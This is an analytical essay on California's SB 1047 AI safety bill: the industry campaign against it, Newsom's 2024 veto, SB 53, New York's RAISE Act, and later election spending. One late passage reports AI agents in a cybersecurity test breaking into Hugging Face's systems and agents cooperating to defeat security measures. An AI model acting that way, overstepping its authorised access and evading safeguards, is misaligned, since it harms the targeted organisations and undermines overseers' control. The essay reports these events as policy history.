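The sponsors also overreached in *Setting the Record Straight*, their reply to members of Congress who had said that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. The sponsors countered that the bill did not require compliance and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had released guidance in July. They were right that the final text did not require compliance, though earlier versions of the bill did. But the July guidance was only a draft, as Wiener acknowledged.

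### From start-up founders to Nancy Pelosi

The campaign against the bill intensified after the Senate approved it in May. On its website, Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to read the bill, phone their Assembly members and post about it online. The Chamber of Progress started a petition. According to *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), Y Combinator wrote to the chairs of the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees, which would handle the bill next. The phrase "little tech" helped the campaign because it drew public attention to founders of small companies rather than to Google or Meta.

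Wiener complained in July that neither Andreessen Horowitz nor Y Combinator had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill, although he had first approached Y Combinator in 2023. Anthropic negotiated specific amendments and changed the text far more than the two investment firms, which concentrated on defeating the bill. Lovely reports that Andreessen Horowitz also hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist.

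In early August, opponents published a burst of op-eds, open letters and policy papers (Pirate Wires, *Groundswell of Opposition to AI Bill 1047*, 2024). Federal politicians joined them at about the same time. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, objected in a letter to Wiener that the bill focused on hypothetical risks and would discourage companies from releasing open models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Wiener replied that he had not heard of her concerns until the letter arrived.

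On 15 August, Lofgren wrote to Newsom asking for a veto, joined by seven other California Democrats in Congress: Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters. They argued that methods for understanding AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill threatened the state's economy "with very little public safety benefit". This was unusual because the Assembly had not yet voted on the bill. Wiener announced his largest amendments the same day, so they were criticising a version that was about to change.

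Pelosi announced her opposition the next day, calling the bill "ill informed" and citing both Li and the members of Congress. OpenAI then sent a letter opposing the bill that cited Pelosi and the other representatives. Lovely sees this as a way of laundering misleading claims through respected people. The politicians may well have been sincere, but the series of statements made the opposition look more independent than it was. It also gave Newsom political cover, since he could side with senior Democrats as well as with technology companies.

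Astral Codex Ten repeats speculation by some supporters that Pelosi opposed the bill to protect investments in AI, or to deny Wiener a success because he might compete with her daughter for her seat in Congress. These were only guesses, and Pelosi's public reasons matched those of the colleagues she cited.

In September, opponents collected signatures online for another *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill. By then, both sides were appealing to him in much the same ways, with petitions, experts and celebrities or famous founders.

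### How much did the opponents spend?

The available figures do not show how much opponents spent fighting SB 1047. All interests together spent nearly $168 million lobbying California's government between July and September 2024, according to an analysis of state data in LAist's *Lobbying activity this past summer cost a record-breaking $168 million* (2024). Google spent the most, $10.7 million, and accounts of the veto sometimes cite that figure as evidence of an enormous campaign against the bill.

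Most of that money went towards opposing other bills. CalMatters (2024) found two large payments in Google's state filing, which together made up about 91 per cent of the company's total. The Computer and Communications Industry Association received $7 million, and the California Taxpayers Association received $2.75 million. Both groups ran advertisements against bills that would have made technology platforms pay for news. The remaining $950,000 or so covered lobbying on more than 30 bills, including SB 1047, and the filing did not list separate amounts for each bill.

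The same problem applies to Amazon, which spent more than $918,000 that quarter, and Meta, which spent nearly $366,000. Both had reason to fight the news bills, so their totals don't measure their effort against SB 1047. Google also gave $107,500 to the campaigns of 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on 13 September, but by then the legislature had passed SB 1047.

Lobbying reports also omit much of what opponents did. A venture capitalist's podcast, a founder's social media post or a professor's op-ed may influence a governor but not appear in a filing as spending on a bill. Wiener told CalMatters that Google's work against SB 1047 inside the Capitol was "not a tidal wave of activity" and that it had been "much more online and on social media".

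In December 2024, Martin Casado, another Andreessen Horowitz partner, said that venture capitalists had an obvious bias and should have a voice in the debate without leading it. He said of the public argument over SB 1047, "But in that case I was actually driving the conversation" (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*).

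## Why did Newsom veto the bill, and what happened when the issue came back?

Opponents of SB 1047 lost every floor vote in the legislature, but Newsom vetoed the bill. Critics had placed more hope in him each time it advanced, according to White and Korte (2024) in Politico's *How California politics killed a nationally important AI bill*. The two reporters thought the veto was among his least surprising actions that year.

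### The reasons Newsom gave

In his letter to the Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), Newsom accepted the bill's aim but objected to its method. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and wrote that California might need to act alone if Congress did not.

Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even basic functions if a large model performed them, without considering how people would use the system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing, and pointed to federal guidance still in preparation.

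Newsom's argument about size is a poor reason to reject the whole bill. If small models can also be dangerous, the obvious remedy is to cover more of them, but the veto left the large ones uncovered too. Still, he had identified a real weakness. A cheap but dangerous model would have stayed below the $100 million minimum whatever computing threshold the state set. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American systems. The company estimated that computing for the underlying model's final training run cost less than $6 million.

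A year after the veto, though, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so he evidently could accept a law that sorted models by size. The best argument that he was consistent is that SB 53 requires much less of the companies above the threshold, so a badly placed threshold does less harm.

Newsom's objection about use fits some AI risks better than others. A system that screens job applicants needs different rules from one that recommends films. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon can seek it from the same general-purpose model that answers customers' questions, and the bill was about that kind of misuse. Newsom also made the requirements sound heavier than they were. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi's line-by-line reply to the veto message, notes that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

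Newsom had a stronger case in asking for evidence, because no standard tests for catastrophic risk existed. But the bill would have produced some of that evidence by making developers run tests and keep records of them. After the veto, Roll Call quoted Wiener's complaint that the companies faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers."

Some who welcomed the veto later doubted that Newsom had meant what he wrote about evidence. *California's AI Contradiction*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised his standard for evidence but accused him of abandoning it in an executive order about 18 months after the veto.

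Newsom's veto message did not mention the whistleblower protections, the audits or CalCompute, and he didn't propose amendments that would have led him to sign the bill. A California governor can strike individual spending items but must otherwise accept or reject a bill whole, so he could not have kept only the parts he liked. But if he objected only to the threshold, he could have said what threshold he would accept.

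On the day of the veto, Newsom signed SB 896, which requires the state's emergency services office to expand its work on AI threats to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties (Governor of California, 2024). He also asked a group of academics, including Fei-Fei Li, to help develop guardrails for AI. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of SB 1047's sponsors, told White and Korte that it was "ironic" to give this job to outspoken opponents of the bill. Li replied that leaving out the people who build AI would be ironic too.

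### Donors, ambition and tax revenue

Many supporters of the bill thought Newsom's written reasons for the veto hid his real ones. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributes the veto to an industry pressure campaign, and Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* makes the same charge in its title.

There is good evidence that Newsom was close to the bill's opponents. White and Korte name Ron Conway, an investor long influential in San Francisco politics who had supported both Newsom and Wiener, among the wealthy people who fought it. Opponents also hired lobbying firms whose principals had ties to the governor. After the veto, Conway offered to work with Newsom on a regulatory framework, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, praised his leadership. But such praise is weak evidence that donors pressured Newsom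 beforehand, and no public record shows a donor asking for the veto in exchange for support. Some of the Hollywood figures who wanted him to sign the bill were also his supporters and donors.

Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, linked technology donors to Newsom's national ambitions, telling White and Korte that angering them is "a scary thing" for someone considering a run for president. This is plausible, but Kamala Harris was the Democratic nominee in September 2024, and Newsom could not expect to run for years. Political scientist Thad Kousser told KQED that a politician in Newsom's position also has to consider how people will judge him in five or ten years. That could have been a reason to sign, since an AI disaster after a veto would have been hard to explain to voters.

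The economic explanation has firmer evidence, some of it from Newsom himself. California relies heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, and swings in the technology industry had recently helped turn a large budget surplus into a deficit. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, doubted that Newsom would ever have signed a bill with so much local opposition, especially from the technology industry. Earlier in September, Newsom had told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that competitiveness." Moving to Texas would not have freed a company from SB 1047, but a governor worried about tax revenue might not have wanted to risk companies leaving anyway.

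Nancy Pelosi's opposition to the bill probably made the veto easier to defend among Democrats, but it's much less clear that Newsom would have signed without it. She was close to Newsom and publicly praised the veto less than an hour after he announced it. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quotes her thanking him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate". Zoe Lofgren, who had written to Newsom with seven other members of Congress, also contacted state legislators before a key vote, but they still passed the bill.

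Newsom may simply have agreed with the industry. He had already resisted limits on self-driving trucks with similar arguments about competitiveness. Lorena Gonzalez, the leader of the California Labor Federation, said that his "favorite word is 'innovation'", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). The article also reports that Benioff is godfather to Newsom's oldest child. Newsom did support some regulation of AI, and signed 17 bills on generative AI that year. His spokesperson said he rejected the idea that a governor had to be either the industry's friend or its enemy.

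These explanations overlap, and the events of 2024 are not enough to fully determine how much each one mattered. A governor who already believes that regulation threatens the state's main industry will listen to its investors, who will have little need to threaten him. The best-supported explanations are his long-held views and the state's dependence on technology companies, because he spoke publicly about both before the veto. Donors and Pelosi may have reinforced a decision he was already inclined to make.

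### What research says about opinion and business power

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known attempt to measure how often public opinion prevails over organised interests. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in national policy between 1981 and 2002. For each change, they estimated support among people with middle and high incomes, recorded which powerful interest groups were for or against it, and checked whether the government had adopted it within four years.

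When Gilens and Page put all three influences into one statistical model, the views of affluent people and interest groups both helped predict the outcome, while the average citizen's views had almost no effect. Even changes that 80 per cent of the public favoured became policy only about 43 per cent of the time.

The main criticism is that middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, so the study has few cases that can show whose opinion matters. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, 2017) reanalysed the data and found that the majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The affluent got their way on 53 per cent of those and the middle class on 47 per cent. This criticism is less damaging to the study's finding on interest groups, which is the one relevant to SB 1047.

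In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public opinion on 39 policies in every state, from abortion to education, and compared it with state law. States with more support for a policy were more likely to have it, but the law matched the majority's view only about half the time. The match was better on prominent issues and in states with a professional legislature and term limits. California has both, and its legislature sided with the majority in the polls, but Newsom's veto was enough to block the bill.

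Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, offers a reason why salience matters so much. Managers generally got the rules they wanted when few voters were paying attention. Politicians then depend on business for expertise, and journalists often adopt its description of the problem. When an issue becomes prominent, politicians have something to lose by siding with business, and its advantages shrink.

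SB 1047 fits this account only in part. Newspapers covered the bill heavily and famous people argued about it, so it was hardly quiet, but few voters seem to have planned to judge Newsom by it. If Culpepper is right, a rise in public concern should have made Newsom more willing to regulate, even though he had many of the same friends. The next two years offered some evidence of whether it did.

### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

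On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower bill on transparency for frontier AI developers.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Developers of covered models | Developers using over 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties for those earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Written, published and enforceable | Written, published and enforceable |
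| Unreasonably risky models | No release | No equivalent rule |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and advisers | Mainly employees who work on catastrophic risk |

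SB 53 also kept CalCompute. It lets members of the public report incidents to the emergency services office and requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the law each year (Governor of California, 2025). But the penalties are small for companies of this size, and a developer that publishes a weak safety plan and follows it has mostly complied.

The academics Newsom had appointed after the veto influenced this design. Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Their June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protections, an incident reporting system and more outside evaluation. They considered computing power a useful first filter, best combined with other measures, which was a more favorable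 view of SB 1047's approach than Newsom's. Wiener then expanded SB 53, which had begun as a bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute. Olle's fear that nothing meaningful would come of the group was too pessimistic, although the law did not require outside evaluation.

Some of the industry also relented. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final vote. Meta called it a positive step, and OpenAI, which had pressed for federal rules instead, welcomed the bill after Newsom signed it. Trade associations such as the Chamber of Progress still opposed it.

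This outcome is consistent with several explanations of the veto. Newsom had asked for expert evidence, received it and signed a law based on it, as his veto message suggested he would. But Wiener had also removed the provisions that the companies most disliked, so Newsom could sign without serious opposition from them. We therefore can't tell from SB 53 whether he would have overruled a united industry.

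New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The agreed version resembles SB 53 and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. Unlike SB 53, it keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

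New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it a few weeks later. Newsom had no such routine way to bargain over SB 1047 once it reached him, which may partly explain why New York got a weaker law at once and California got one only after a veto. But both states dropped the proposed ban on releasing unreasonably risky models after the bill reached a Democratic governor.

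### The Hugging Face break-in and Newsom's order

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. California officials said the incident fell below SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt.

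SB 1047's broader definition covered a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Lawyers could have argued about whether the break-in raised that risk, but OpenAI would have had a much harder time treating a report as optional.

On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order in response to this and similar incidents. In the opening recitals of *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), he cited both apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons and AI agents that had worked together to defeat security measures. He had just signed two laws on outside scrutiny of AI. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

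The order told the Government Operations Agency to put both laws into effect sooner. It also told the agency to consult the emergency services office, convene experts and recommend changes to state law. According to *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026), the experts were to consider four proposals:

- placing independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies;
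- having outsiders check the safety documents that companies already file;
- advancing the creation of a "kill switch" for frontier models and testing it regularly;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include events like the Hugging Face break-in.

The order had no legal force over the laboratories, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Newsom sets November 16 deadline to study frontier AI kill switch*, so no company had to build a kill switch, admit an auditor or pause a model. A governor can direct state agencies, but new duties for companies would need legislation. Even so, Newsom was asking for advice on requirements he had rejected two years earlier, including outside checks and a way to shut models down.

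The agency's recommendations, published on 18 November, went beyond SB 1047 in some respects. The 2024 bill would have let each developer write its own safety protocol, but the agency wants the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. It also wants the state to be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Under SB 1047, the state would have had to ask a court. The agency also proposes letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

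None of this is law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Unless the legislature acts within weeks, his successor will decide what to sign. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom had raised the possibility of a special legislative session. He could take credit for strong proposals without having to defend them against the industry for long.

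The timing of Newsom's change supports Culpepper's account. Kuang attributes the change to growing public alarm over the hacking incidents and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. Newsom was by then a likely candidate for president in 2028, and he used the order to attack Donald Trump's refusal to regulate. His ambition, which may have made him cautious about AI rules in 2024, now gave him a reason to demand them.

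But this change also followed from his stated principles, since he had asked for evidence of danger and the incidents supplied some. Industry opinion had shifted too, and several leaders had just endorsed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for a slowdown in AI development. Newsom was responding to an alarmed public, better evidence and a divided industry at the same time, so his change of position does not show that public concern alone would have changed his mind.

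### Money and elections

Since the veto, both sides have built organisations to influence elections. In August 2025, backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. The group wants a single national AI policy instead of separate state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

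Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to the group. That was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had reported, but far more than the sponsors of SB 1047 could have hoped for in 2024. The side with public support now depends partly on money from an AI company that has its own interest in which rules its competitors face.

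In 2024 the bill's opponents had mostly tried to persuade one governor. A large election fund can discourage legislators everywhere from writing such bills by giving them reason to fear an expensive campaign against them. It can also backfire by drawing attention to an issue that most voters would otherwise have ignored.

Wiener's fight with the industry did not end his career. In November 2026, San Francisco voters elected him to the House seat Pelosi was giving up. He was also well known for his work on housing and transport, so his victory is weak evidence of how many people based their vote on AI.
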